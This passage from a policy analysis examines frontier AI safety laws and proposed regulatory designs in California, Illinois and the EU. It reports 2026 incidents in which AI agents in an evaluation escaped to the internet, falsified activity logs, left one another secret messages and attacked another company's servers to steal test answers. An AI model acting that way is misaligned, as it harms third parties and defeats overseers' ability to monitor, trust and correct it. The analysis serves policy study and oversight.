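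The gap also limits what Illinois can learn from its audits. An auditor will compare a developer's conduct with that developer's own standards, so the company that promised least may have the easiest audit, and two companies could both pass when one is far more dangerous than the other. The Center for American Entrepreneurship, which wants federal regulation instead, argues in *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* that without a trusted evaluation framework the audits could be inconsistent or "even meaningless". "Meaningless" is too strong, because an auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised to run, which outsiders usually cannot.

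### What developers published, and what they took back

The leading developers had safety frameworks before any law required them. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, and Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. The legislature acknowledged this practice in SB 53's opening findings but said that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail.

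In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53's requirements and said that its existing Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary safety policy. Having two documents lets the company set higher goals in the voluntary policy than it promises to meet in the compliance framework. It also means that readers have to know which promises Anthropic regards as legally binding.

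In its original policy, Anthropic committed not to train or release models above a given level of danger until it had adequate safeguards for them. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It added that the science of testing had not produced clear answers about when a model crosses a danger threshold, and that a single company could not meet some of the strictest security requirements without help from governments. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduces regular risk reports and a published list of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as targets rather than firm commitments.

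SB 53 probably did not cause this change, although it looks like the retreat from enforceable promises that the theory predicts. Anthropic had already put its legal obligations in a separate document, and its main reason for the change was competition. It is hard for a company to keep a commitment that makes it fall behind rivals who have not made the same one. SB 53 does not solve this problem because it lets each developer set its own standard. A minimum standard for all developers would have made Anthropic's original promise easier to keep.

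The first public accusation that a developer had broken SB 53 came in the same month. On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that the framework required extra safeguards to prevent such a model from deceiving people or undermining their control over it. The group argued that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore violated both its framework and the law.

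OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with the law.

Outsiders could raise the question only because OpenAI had published both the framework and a safety report on the model, so disclosure partly worked. But the dispute did not support Braithwaite's hope that a company's own rules would be easier to enforce, because the parties disagreed about the meaning of a rule OpenAI had written itself. SB 53's good-faith exception might protect OpenAI's statements about its compliance if its reading was reasonable, but the exception covers only statements, so it would not excuse a failure to follow the framework.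 The Midas Project cannot sue under SB 53 over the alleged failure, and OpenAI can reword the disputed passage for future models.

### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, the law faced a more serious test. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) exploited a software flaw to get access to the internet. They faked parts of their activity logs and left one another secret messages on a message board. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 of them joined an attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the evaluation.

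At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law's definition helps explain why. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Kind of incident | The OpenAI intrusion |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, resulting in death or injury | The agents attacked another company's servers, and nobody was reported hurt |
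| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | Far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model causes death or injury | Control failed, but without reported injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The fourth kind is the closest fit, because the agents falsified records that people could have used to monitor them. It excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but that exclusion may not apply, because the agents were being tested on hacking skill, not on whether they would deceive OpenAI. The case would then depend on whether the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which is a matter of judgement. The state's officials decided that the incident did not qualify. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan,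 who chairs the committee that held the hearing, thinks the answer is unclear.

The public learned the details anyway, through an investigation that OpenAI allowed on its own terms. The researchers, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, agreed to cover only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the problem. A regulator would most want to know about these two things, since the framework is supposed to cover both.

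Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. Reuters linked OpenAI to another case in May, in which agents took over a German website. SB 53 did not require reports of those incidents either, according to Mission Local. The Office of Emergency Services replied that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

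By early September, Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced an investigation into the OpenAI intrusion but no penalty. OpenAI's framework must explain how the company manages the risk that a model used internally evades oversight. If OpenAI did not do what it promised in the framework, Bonta could sue even if the incident was not reportable. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

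OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but in August, after its own cybersecurity incidents, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*; Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. Newsom's office answered that SB 53 was always meant to change as new threats appeared.

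### A first step, but towards what

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted these difficulties in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), pointing out that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped the requirement to reduce opposition, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

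Supporters of narrow laws see the missing requirements as an advantage. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure and incident reporting leave developers room to experiment, whereas rigid technical rules or approval before release would not. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of all three state laws, likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

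This is the usual case for management-based regulation. It is a good argument against writing detailed technical rules now, but a weaker one against verification, because an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests in its own framework without telling it which tests to run, which leaves the company free to experiment.

The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, which requires companies to disclose their affairs and leaves investors to judge them. Disclosure alone works less well for AI, because an investor who dislikes what a company reports can sell the shares, but a person hurt in an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model or read the developer's safety framework. Securities law also requires outside audits, and Illinois is the only state that requires them of AI developers.

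In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to put such laws into practice, with Scott Singer as lead writer. It describes SB 53 as a way for governments to avoid two risks, locking in bad rules by regulating too early and leaving people exposed to serious harm by waiting. A law that makes companies disclose what they know can produce the evidence for better rules later. Singer and colleagues write that under this approach government trusts companies to design their own risk management but has the power to verify their claims. They say its success will depend on several decisions, including which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. Some of the contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the Office of Emergency Services, so they know the subject well but may have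 a stake in it.

SB 53 fits the "trust" half of Singer and colleagues' description better than the "verify" half. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the law requires no one to check whether a framework is sound or whether the developer follows it. The intrusion also weakens the case for the law as a source of evidence, because it is one of the most informative incidents so far and the public learned of it through a voluntary disclosure. Singer and colleagues themselves want California to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents, and to build its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

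According to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, two laws that California passed in 2026 set up a certification scheme for outside AI auditors, with a registry due to be fully running by January 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

### AB 1 and the federal draft

On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill to fill several of these gaps. According to her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill would widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include the summer's loss-of-control cases. Developers would have to report an incident within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. They would also have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, not just before releasing it. The OpenAI agents escaped during an internal test,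 so a check before release would have come too late.

AB 1 would also change who is covered. It would define a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. SB 53 uses a revenue test, which can miss a well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold much. AB 1 would also lower the computing threshold by a factor of ten, to 10²⁵ operations, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz 2026), a commentary that strongly supports the bill.

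For verification, the state would assign evaluators to work inside the large developers. Developers would not choose their own examiners, which removes one source of the bias that the Gujarat trial found among pollution auditors. AB 1 would also add substantive safety requirements to the existing transparency rules, so the evaluators, unlike the Illinois auditors, would have more than a company's own framework to measure it against.

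The bill's emergency powers come closest to a harsh default. The Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). A suspension could cost a developer far more than $1 million. But officials would first have to decide that the danger justified it, probably in a hurry and with incomplete information, whereas a penalty default would put that burden on the company. A companion bill, SB 27, would go further and let the state limit the computing power that developers devote to AI research.

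Both bills have the attorney general's support, but Congress could override them. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have released a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act, which would create a federal framework and, for three years after it passed, override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December 2026. Newsweek reports that it could conflict with some of California's proposed rules on testing and controlling AI development.

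Daniel Didech, the lead sponsor of SB 315 in the Illinois House, told NBC News that "the states shouldn't be doing this" and that a federal approach would be best. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks that Congress could build on. A single federal law could spare developers conflicting requirements and set one minimum standard for all of them.

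If Congress passed the draft in mid-2027 and it covered laws like SB 315, the override would last until mid-2030, and Illinois could not start the country's first compulsory audits of AI developers in 2028 as planned. California's SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law overrides it. If that happened and the federal framework contained no similar duty, California's developers could treat their published promises as voluntary again.

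## The European code of practice as a model plan for AI developers

The European Union's AI Act gives officials a model plan to compare with a developer's own, which the American state laws do not. The Act sets broad duties for the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice describes one way to meet them. A developer that does not follow the code must show the European Commission, which enforces these duties through its AI Office, that it meets them by other means.

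### Broad duties and one accepted way to meet them

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The rules have no revenue test, so they can apply to a well-funded start-up that has not sold anything.

Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55(1) also requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from attack.

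The Act does not specify how many tests are enough or how much risk is too much. But Article 55(2), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, lets developers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a formal technical standard for the whole bloc. Developers that follow neither "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". Following a harmonised standard will create a legal presumption that the developer complies, to the extent that the standard covers its duties, but following the code does not create that presumption.

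Article 56 gave developers a reason to help produce a code, because the Commission could impose common rules of its own if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. The drafters missed the Act's deadline of 2 May but published the code on 10 July, about three weeks before the Commission could have imposed its rules. The threat was weaker than the deadline in American waste law, because the Commission could choose not to act and its rules might have been no harsher than the code.

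### What the safety chapter asks for

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety chapter is limited to models with systemic risk. It requires each signatory to write a framework explaining how it will assess and reduce those risks, when it will test a model during development, who is responsible and how it will keep the document up to date. Every signatory has to examine four risks and look for others. The four are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation of people.

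In its framework, the developer must define levels of risk and justify which ones it treats as acceptable. Suppose a developer decides that, without certain safeguards, it will not release a model that can break into a well-defended company network unaided. It must explain why those safeguards would be enough, and leave a margin of safety in case the model is more capable than its tests show. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. California's law, by contrast, only requires a developer to describe how it approaches such decisions.

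However, the developer chooses the levels itself, much as a food plant chooses the cooking temperature in its HACCP plan. Two developers could follow the code and still accept quite different risks. The meat regulator supplemented plants' own limits with salmonella standards, but the code has no equivalent number for AI.

For each model, the developer also writes a report that applies the framework. The report describes the model and its expected uses, gives the evaluation results, lists the safeguards and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also identify what would invalidate that conclusion, such as a new technique for getting round a safeguard. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified.

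| Document | What the AI Office receives | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | The full text, within five business days of the developer confirming it | A summary, if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model report | The full report by the time of release, or an interim one with the rest up to 15 business days later | A summary, on the same condition |
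| Serious incident report | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The code does not require publication |

The AI Office does not have to approve any of these documents before a model goes on sale, so the system is closer to a duty to file a plan than to Canada's old practice of reviewing fish companies' plans in advance.

A framework under the code is also less binding than one under California's SB 53. A signatory commits to following its framework, but breaking that voluntary commitment does not in itself breach the Act. The Commission would have to show that the developer had failed in a duty such as those in Article 55, using the broken commitment as evidence. This gives developers less reason to write vaguely, but makes a clear breach of a framework harder to punish.

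### How good an alternative has to be

The code is a model plan for developers that sign it and an informal benchmark for those that don't. Article 55(2) puts the burden of proof on a developer outside the code, as an equivalence test should. But the developer's alternative only has to be "adequate" for meeting the Act's duties, which is a looser standard than New York's requirement that harassment policies be at least as good as the state's model.

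The Commission is likely to start from the code even when a developer hasn't signed it. Its guidelines of July 2025 suggest that such a developer could submit a gap analysis comparing its own measures with those in the code. A developer that skips outside evaluation, for example, would have to explain what it does instead. If its own staff spend three months trying to break the model, the Commission must decide whether that is as good as a shorter test by outsiders who have no stake in the release. There is no agreed way to make this comparison, whereas a regulator can compare two ways of chilling fish by measuring the histamine in the fish.

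The safety chapter also lets signatories replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective. This equivalence test is easier to apply because the objectives are narrower. For example, a developer that controls access to its model weights in an unusual way can test its controls by hiring a team to try to steal the weights.

### Who signed, and what refusal costs

Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has since shrunk to 21, but it still includes all five of those companies, as well as Anthropic. Many of the others are small firms not covered by the safety chapter, which applies only to the few developers of the most advanced models.

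xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories.

Meta refused to sign the code at all. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Meta must still show that it complies with the Act through "alternative adequate means". Neither Meta nor the Commission appears to have published what the company has had to show, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding that requirement is in practice.

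Developers that refuse to sign the code miss some benefits. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) explains that signatories gain legal certainty that others lack. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act lets the Commission take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

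An invented example suggests how small this advantage may be. Suppose a developer has a 5 percent chance of a fine whether or not it signs, and the fine would be €200 million for a signatory and €300 million for anyone else. Signing saves it €5 million on average. If signing also saves it €3 million in answering officials' questions, the total benefit is €8 million. If the developer earns an extra €2 million for each day a new model is on the market, a measure in the code that delayed release by more than four days would outweigh that benefit.

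That calculation applies only to measures that go beyond what the developer would need for an adequate alternative. If the Commission insisted on equally demanding alternatives, refusing would save nothing. If it accepted weak ones, refusing would be attractive, and signatories might start to leave.

Staying outside the code is therefore at most a mild penalty default. A developer that refuses to sign has the same Article 55 duties as a signatory and can release a model while the Commission is still assessing its alternative means of compliance. Meta evidently judged that staying outside would be less burdensome than signing. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed, but they already had safety frameworks, which made signing easier, so their decision does not prove that the default is harsh.

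### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents under Article 91, evaluate models under Article 92, order corrective measures under Article 93 and impose fines under Article 101. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, more than a thousand times California's maximum for one violation.

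The EU's AI Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the Act's rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and for those built into regulated products to August 2028, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models went ahead on schedule.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told the news site Euractiv that officials wanted to know how developers prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler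 leurs pratiques de sécurité*). More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request can expect a second request and then a fine.

Virkkunen said that some developers did not get a request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. That suggests cooperation can spare a developer some formal scrutiny. But the first two companies reported to be under investigation, OpenAI and Anthropic, are both signatories. The inquiries concern break-ins by their AI agents. According to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

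By early December the Commission had announced no fines or orders to withdraw a model. In September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would hurt a developer far more than losing the benefits of the code. But the Commission has to justify a recall, and it has the same power over signatories and companies that refused to sign.

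It also needs people who can judge the evidence. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Since only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, that may be enough to read the reports on a few dozen models, but probably not to repeat many of the tests. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said that the office has the legal powers but needs more resources, expertise and political backing (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

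Lawyers also dispute whether these powers apply to a model that is still in testing. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, points out that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market. The Commission says a developer's duties last from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. If the Commission is wrong, the Act would not cover the escapes of 2026.

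### Incidents, summaries and the drafting of the code

The Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. Its definition covers deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of fundamental rights. The code adds deadlines for signatories: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

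OpenAI reported its agents' attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office, although Californian officials decided that the same attack fell below their state's threshold. The company did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, an online software library. Independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, and suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly.

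Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, complain that companies still decide how, when and what to report. The Commission has tried to make reporting easier with a standard form, and it says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. That assurance may encourage a company that fears blame, but it does less for a company that believes it has nothing to report. Such a company would need examples of near misses that are reportable.

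The code gives the public less information than California's law, which requires large developers to publish the framework itself. Under the code, a developer could argue that the public doesn't need even a summary. Confidentiality makes it safer for developers to admit weaknesses, but confidential reports protect the public only if officials read them closely and act on them.

The difference matters less for developers that also operate in California, because they have to publish a framework there anyway and one document can serve both purposes. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the European code but also on SB 53. The full European model reports are still not public, so outsiders must rely on the results each company chooses or is required to release.

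Critics also objected to the industry's role in drafting the code. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, complained in 2025 that developers had privileged access to the drafters through separate workshops. Virkkunen's endorsement, quoted by IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, did little to ease this concern, since it described the code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs."

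The Commission's defence is that independent experts drafted the code and many other groups took part. Developers also had to be involved, since they know most about how their models work and fail. Meta's refusal to sign suggests that the industry did not get everything it wanted, but the companies that did sign may still have steered the code towards practices they already followed. A model plan based on those practices is realistic and can bring a careless developer up to the level of its rivals, but it will do little to make the leading developers safer.

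## What a harsh default for frontier AI could be and where the design falls short

Under the American state laws and the European code, a frontier AI developer with a weak safety plan is not much worse off than one with a strong plan. A legislature could change that by setting a harsh default and exempting developers whose plans officials accept.

### Why the design suits frontier AI

People who want AI regulated often ask for "guardrails", but Coglianese and Crum prefer a leash. A road guardrail is fixed, and they consider an equivalent for AI unrealistic. For example, a rule written for the chatbots of 2023 might have limited what a model could tell a user about poisons, but it would have done nothing about agents that leave one another secret messages and attack another company's servers. A leash is flexible, but it protects passers-by only if someone keeps a firm grip on it.

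*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) considers when a regulator should rely on developers' own arguments instead of specific rules. It proposes adapting the safety case, which British offshore operators already use, to a single AI system in a stated setting. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise, so the developer bears the burden of proof, as a penalty default requires.

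A safety case also has to prove more than a frontier AI framework does. A framework might require extra safeguards once a model can help a novice make nerve gas. In a safety case, the developer has to show that a particular model cannot do so and explain why a model just below that threshold is safe enough to release.

According to Buhl and colleagues, safety cases work better than specific rules when experts can't name the precise measures that would make a system safe, when developers know much more than the regulator, and when the law covers only a few companies. They judged all three conditions likely to hold for frontier AI, although they were unsure that the number of developers would stay small. They also preferred safety cases when risk is high, because high risk justifies the expense. In 2024 they called high risk from frontier AI only "possible" because experts disagreed about it,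 but the break-ins of 2026 make it easier to accept that the risk is high.

Prior approval is affordable because there are so few developers. Suppose ten developers each submit four models a year, and six specialists spend two months reviewing each model. The regulator would need 40 specialists, who at $500,000 each would cost $20 million a year, or $2 million per developer. The European AI Office's evaluation unit already has nearly 40 staff.

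A legislature would still have to choose the default. These are four candidates:

| Default | Way out | Who judges the plan | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm | Certification | A private body approved by the state | The developer can't pay for the worst disasters |
| No release | Approval of the model's safety case | A government agency | Use inside the company can continue |
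| Limits on computing power or AI-run research | Approval of a plan for going faster | A government agency | Outsiders can't easily see a breach |
| A detailed rulebook | A plan that protects the public at least as well | A government agency, using the rulebook as a benchmark | Officials have to write the rules and keep them strict |

### Liability that certification lifts

In 2025 the policy writer Dean Ball proposed a system of private governance for frontier AI. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers that chose to take part. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

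California considered a similar exchange in SB 813. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), the March 2025 version would have given civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model that a private body had certified. The attorney general would have chosen the certifying bodies. By May, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations (2025), the immunity had been reduced to a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove.

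Later versions moved away from that exchange. In January 2026 the industry group TechNet complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives" (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2026). The governor approved the final version on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes a voluntary framework for independent assessments and mentions no protection from lawsuits. California will therefore have qualified assessors, but developers have little legal reason to submit their safety work to them.

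The original exchange would have worked only if developers feared being sued. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 percent chance each year that its model will contribute to an attack causing $10 billion of damage. If it always had to pay, its expected loss would be $100 million a year, and it would be willing to spend $30 million on certification. But victims usually have to prove that the developer was careless and that this helped cause the harm. If they won one time in five, the expected loss would fall to $20 million, which is less than the price of certification.

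Liability is weakest against the largest disasters. A company worth $100 billion loses everything whether it causes $100 billion of damage or $1 trillion, so liability for the other $900 billion gives it no further reason to be careful.

Immunity can also make a developer less careful after certification, much as Guerrero and Innes found with complete immunity for environmental audits. A presumption of reasonable care is safer because a developer that ignores a danger after certification can still lose in court.

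A state has clear authority over its own liability law, although its immunity might not protect a developer sued under another state's law. The default is also proportionate in that it keeps no model off the market. The greater difficulty is that if several private certifiers compete for developers' fees, the most lenient will attract the most customers. The early bill drew on bodies such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*. The article supports the approach but concedes that independent evaluators bring risks. Assigning a certifier to each developer, as in the Gujarat trial, would reduce the certifiers' conflict of interest.

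### No release without approval

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in June 2026 for regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. In an essay quoted by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, he proposed that qualified third parties test every model above a computing threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. If a model did not meet high standards, its release should be "blocked or reversed".

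A ban on selling a new model without approval would be a much harsher default than a fine. A developer that expects the model to bring in an extra $2 million a day would lose $730 million in a year without approval, while California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The agency would also need little information to enforce the ban, because a company can't sell a model to the public in secret.

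The threat to withhold a new model is more credible than many bans, because carrying it out would not close the company or take away the models its customers already use. The agency would still face growing pressure to approve the new model if hospitals or the armed forces wanted it. Delay can also harm the public, for instance if the model is good at finding software flaws that defenders need to fix. The agency could reduce that harm by allowing release to a few hundred vetted users during its review.

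Approval works best for a product that stays the same. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell concluded that a simple version of the approval system for new medicines would fit frontier AI badly. The product is hard to define, its possible harms are deeply uncertain, and many companies may shape how people use one model. A drug company tests a fixed molecule, but an AI developer may retrain its model after testing it, and customers may connect the model to tools that nobody tested. Carpenter and Ezell think better tests and experience with other forms of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems.

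The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch partly addresses the problem of a changing product. The developer leaves a margin for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and tools, and for some additional training, and has to submit a new case once the model has used up that margin. An approval could work the same way, with the agency reviewing large changes and ignoring small ones, but someone would still have to measure how much the model had improved.

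Congress could probably require approval for commercial releases nationwide. A state law would be more vulnerable because Congress could override it. Developers might also argue that a ban on publishing a model restricts speech.

However, a release ban does nothing about escapes during internal tests, like the one at OpenAI. To cover them, the default has to apply before the company uses the model internally.

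### Limits on computing power and AI-run research

California's SB 27, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026, deals with what happens inside the company. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who strongly support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors, explain the bill's two main limits in *Analyzing SB 27*.

One limit is a cap on the share of computing power that a developer may spend on frontier research and development. The other is a waiting period after the last change to a new model's weights. During that period, the developer could train the model, test it, sell it or use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier AI research. The limits would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and had trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. The bill does not yet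 specify the size of the cap or the length of the waiting period.

These limits are mandatory, so even an excellent safety plan would not loosen them. But the waiting period could easily become a penalty default. Suppose it lasted six months, and a developer could cut it to two by convincing the state that the developer could safely use the model in its own research. If each month were worth $60 million to the developer, an accepted safety case would be worth $240 million. Officials could let the full period run without shutting anything down, so developers would have reason to believe the threat.

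The cap is easier to get round. A developer that can use only half of its computing power for research could double its research by doubling its total computing power. The bill also lets each developer choose how to count operations. Suppose a company uses 100 old chips to serve customers and 100 new ones for research. If the new chips have four times the old ones' rated speed, research takes up 400 of 500 units, or 80 percent. If in practice they run only twice as fast, research takes up 200 of 300 units, or 67 percent. The company could report the lower figure without changing how it uses its chips.

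Lifland and colleagues point out other gaps. Both limits exempt models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations, and methods are improving so fast that a new model below the threshold may outperform an older one above it. Start-ups could also do the research with a large developer's models and pass the results back to that developer. Independent checks on how developers divide their computing power would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator could not audit developers before then.

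Lifland and colleagues estimate that the bill might gain about a year, but they call that quite optimistic. They also worry that it will come too late. Its limits would begin on 1 April 2027, and White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislative session starts in earnest only on 4 January.

A limit on all frontier research is harder to justify than a limit on one dangerous model because it also restricts harmless or useful work. From July 2027 the Office of Emergency Services could impose further limits, but it would first have to make regulatory findings and review less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. These requirements protect developers from arbitrary orders but put the burden of proof back on the state. Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 but writes that a year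 earlier he would have been too worried about poor or excessive enforcement. If officials set a limit too strictly, exempting developers who have good evidence would reduce the damage.

### A rulebook that an approved plan replaces

A government could instead write detailed safety rules and let a developer replace them with its own plan if the plan protects the public at least as well. The rules might ban internet access during tests of hacking ability, require 60 days of outside testing and require developers to keep model weights on isolated machines. A developer that found a safer way to give its test systems some internet access could apply to use that method.

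Buhl and colleagues note that specific rules are usually public and clear-cut, so third parties can scrutinise them and officials can enforce them consistently. A safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, and its reviewers must use their own judgement. A penalty default can combine the two approaches, which Buhl and colleagues treat as alternatives, by applying the rulebook until the regulator accepts a developer's safety case.

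This combination also makes the regulator's ignorance less of a problem. A default rulebook can be clumsy as long as it is safe, because developers it doesn't suit can apply to leave it, which they couldn't do if it were mandatory. The default is also more proportionate than a ban on release, since a developer can comply and keep selling. Developers can believe that officials will enforce it, because enforcement doesn't require shutting anyone down.

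A rulebook fails if it becomes too easy, because developers would then stay under the old rules and have no reason to show the regulator anything better. The FDA took years to change its advice on chilling fish, and AI changes much faster. The law could make the rulebook expire every year unless officials renewed it, and temporarily ban new releases if they missed the date. That would resemble the hazardous-waste deadline, which gave companies a reason to help the agency finish its standards.

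The European Union already has most of what such a rulebook would need. If its code applied in full to every developer without an alternative approved by the Commission before release, staying outside the code would be harder than it is for Meta now. But under the code, each developer sets its own levels of acceptable risk, so the rulebook would also need some common minimum standards. Legislators would have to amend the AI Act to make both changes. This is probably the best starting point of the four candidates, because officials would have something concrete to compare a plan with.

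### Risks that developers and regulators cannot measure

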